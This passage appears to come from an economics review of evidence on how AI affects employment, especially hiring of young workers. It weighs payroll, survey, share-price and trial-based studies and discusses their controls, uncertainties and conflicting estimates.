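Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the other three fifths. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (1 − 0.89 / 1.10). Older workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by 6 percent. The gap came from less hiring rather than more departures, and base pay hardly differed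 between more and less exposed occupations.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these patterns descriptive. A causal reading requires that, without AI, young people's employment would have grown at the same rate in the most exposed fifth of occupations as in the least exposed fifth. Critics have proposed several reasons why it would not, and the table shows how the estimate changes with controls for them. The estimate is the difference in employment growth between the two groups, in percentage points.

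| Controls | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −25.0 to −10.8 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −25.8 to −9.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −24.2 to −6.2 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 | −19.5 to 1.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19.2 to 3.2 |

Rising interest rates seem to explain little of the gap, which kept widening after rates had peaked. The measure of sensitivity to interest rates uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss some of the effect on office work.

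Lambert and Schindler found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent effect of AI on junior hiring. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated that analysis as closely as they could on payroll data, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. They suspect that the data explain the difference. Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job advertisements and defined juniors by role, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues defined them by age.

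Controlling for education weakens the estimate the most. If something other than AI hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, the estimate with that control, −9.1, is the better figure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that AI may particularly harm educated workers because it is good at the book knowledge that schools teach, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. The data can hardly settle this, since no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent college graduates.

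Other critics argue that exposed jobs were already in decline before ChatGPT. Relative to the least exposed fifth, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth rose to about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level by mid-2020, then fell by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic boom and were complete by November 2022. If employment had only been returning to normal, the fall would have stopped there, but it continued for another 17 points. This is good evidence that the boom alone doesn't explain the result, but it doesn't rule out a slower change that was already under way.

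The size of the gap is also uncertain outside ADP's customers, which tend to be larger firms. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in ADP's payroll data. It was 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, with an interval from 5.5 points to a gap of 1.1 points in the opposite direction. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, but very different ones for education, health and public administration. Revised population weights in the survey explain some of the difference.

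Controlling for firm-wide changes also shrinks the estimate. In an earlier version of the study, the estimated decline for exposed young workers was 16 percent with these controls. The latest estimate is about 7 percent for the most exposed fifth and 11 percent for the next fifth, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that these figures have become more sensitive to how they specify the regression.

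The study's best evidence that AI itself reduced young people's employment is that their employment fell by 9.8 percent (standard error 1.8) for each standard deviation of AI use that automates tasks, but did not fall significantly with use that assists workers. However, these measures of use come from conversations with Claude, and Yin and Ogut showed that estimates can change a lot with the choice of AI platform.

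A government survey of households gives some independent support. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* finds that each standard-deviation rise in an occupation's AI exposure was associated with a fall of about 8 percent in the number of workers under 30, with no significant change in total employment. The same comparison for 2017 to 2022 shows no such pattern. Most of the decline came from office and customer service jobs and from people without a college degree, not from programmers. The paper does not claim to identify a causal effect, and it cites Nordic studies that found little effect on young workers. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* considers claims of harm to particular groups premature.

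### Job advertisements after the release of a coding agent

AI agents spread later than chatbots. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) studied how hiring changed after Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, a coding agent, on 29 September 2025. They used data from OpenRouter, a service that connects users to hundreds of AI models. Agents accounted for about 9 percent of the text processed there in September 2025 and 77 percent a year later.

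Borri and colleagues did not observe how much each firm used agents, so they inferred its exposure from its share price. For each listed firm they estimated

rᵢ = αᵢ + βᵢF + γᵢm + εᵢ

over the 26 weeks before the release. Here rᵢ is the firm's weekly return, F is the growth in agent use on OpenRouter that week, and m is the return on the whole market. A firm has a high β if its shares tended to beat the market in weeks when agent use grew quickly. Borri and colleagues then compared the number of jobs that firms with high and low β advertised after the release.

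A firm with a β one standard deviation higher had 4.7 percent lower growth in job advertisements over the next six months, with an interval from 1.6 to 7.8 percent. Growth was 4.5 percent lower for non-senior jobs and a statistically insignificant 0.4 percent lower for senior ones. Advertised wages did not fall. Advertising by firms with higher and lower β had not differed significantly in the months before the release, which supports the assumption that it would otherwise have followed similar trends.

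It is less clear that β measures exposure to agents. The estimate uses at most 26 weekly returns, starting with the week in April 2025 when the United States announced tariffs on most of its imports. A company's shares could have moved with agent use that spring by coincidence, and the tariffs could also have affected its later hiring. Controls for industry, size and recent performance reduce this problem but probably don't remove it. Makers of durable goods such as cars had the highest average β, which is surprising for a measure of exposure to coding tools.

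Borri and colleagues found that firms with a β one standard deviation higher were 1.4 percentage points more likely to mention AI agents in their financial filings over the next six months, compared with an average of 5.5 percent. The link is statistically strong, but most of the variation in β is unrelated to these mentions. The measure also covers agents of every kind, and coding accounted for only a third of the text in a sample of OpenRouter's traffic from mid-2026.

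Fewer advertisements also don't necessarily mean fewer jobs, since a firm may advertise less when fewer of its staff are leaving or when it fills several posts with one advertisement. The sample covers 18 percent of American online job advertisements, all from listed companies, so it leaves out small private firms, which may have reacted differently.

### Bans, staggered rollouts and trials

Studying interruptions to AI access avoids the problem that firms choose AI for their own reasons. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used Italy's 2023 block of ChatGPT to compare the hourly output of programmers in Italy and elsewhere in Europe on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while Italians used tools that get around internet blocks more. The comparison assumes that nothing else disrupted Italian programmers that week,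 which is plausible, but the effect was too brief to show how AI affects employment or pay.

Other studies use the staggered rollout of an AI tool inside a firm. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a company that gave an AI assistant to about 5,000 customer support workers at different times. Workers with the assistant resolved about 15 percent more issues an hour, and the least experienced gained most. The estimate would be biased if managers gave the assistant first to teams that were about to improve anyway.

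Randomising access removes that worry. In a trial across many large firms, Eleanor Dillon and co-authors gave a random half of about 7,000 office workers access to Microsoft's Copilot. The workers who used it spent about two hours less a week on email, but the mix of their tasks did not detectably change. Humlum and Vestergaard point out that these workers mainly used Copilot for tasks they could do without coordinating with colleagues. If whole departments had received it, they might have reorganised their work.

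These trials give the most credible estimates of how AI affects an individual worker's output and time. They cannot measure its effect on employment, because a firm sees what the tool does and then decides how many people the whole team needs, rather than deciding separately for the workers randomly given access. To measure that effect, a trial would have to randomise access across whole workplaces and follow their hiring for years.

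### Signs and sizes

| Source of variation | Technology and period | What it compares | Main result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University ties | Mostly machine learning, 2010s to 2023 | Firms, and occupations within them | More jobs at firms that invest in AI; modest total effect |
| Employer encouragement | Chatbots, to December 2024 | Danish workers and workplaces | No change in earnings or hours (within 2% either way) |
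| Occupational exposure | Chatbots and agents, to June 2026 | American occupations | Employment at ages 22 to 25 down 17.9 points (10.8 to 25.0) |
| Share prices | Agents, October 2025 to June 2026 | American listed firms | Job advertisements down 4.7% over six months (1.6 to 7.8) |
| Staggered access | An AI assistant, 2020 to 2021 | Workers in one firm | About 15% more issues resolved an hour |

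Recent studies agree more than their headline figures suggest. In the payroll data, people aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 percent of workers, and 57 percent of them had jobs in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. A 21-point gap in growth for these young workers in exposed occupations is at most 0.10 × 0.57 × 21 = 1.2 percent of total employment. The fall in job advertisements also implies a small loss of employment. If a firm refills 30 percent of its jobs each year (an invented figure) and hires 4.7 percent fewer people for six months, its headcount falls by 0.30 × 0.5 × 4.7 = 0.7 percent. Either loss would fit within the Danish bound of 2 percent.

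The Danish and American results conflict over young workers. The American data run later, but that does not explain the conflict, because the payroll gap was already about 13 points in 2024, when the Danish study ends. A better explanation is that the studies make different comparisons. The American study compares occupations, so it picks up everything that happened to exposed jobs at all firms, whether or not AI caused it, while the Danish comparison of workplaces picks up only what employers that encouraged AI use did differently. Both results would follow if firms everywhere cut junior hiring in anticipation of AI, or if something else, such as remote work, made exposed jobs harder for beginners to get. The gap began to open in 2023, before most firms made serious use of AI, so something other than AI probably explains part of it.

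Estimates from a single design do change with the period studied. The payroll shortfall grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, the decline among workers under 30 is 3 to 5 percent for three-year periods ending in 2025 and about 8 percent for those ending in 2026. The Danish evidence may also be changing. When Bonin and colleagues followed firms to late 2025, they found lower employment at small firms that had adopted AI early. Better AI could explain the growing losses, but so could prolonged weak hiring, which hurts new entrants to the labour market most.

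The kind of technology probably explains why firms that invested in AI in the 2010s grew and hired more junior staff. They were building their own systems and new products, which required more people, often recent graduates, whereas a firm that subscribes to a chatbot doesn't need a new department. Studies of American regions over much the same years instead find lower employment in zones more exposed to AI. Both findings could be right if growing firms took business from others nearby and those competitors lost more jobs than the growing firms added.
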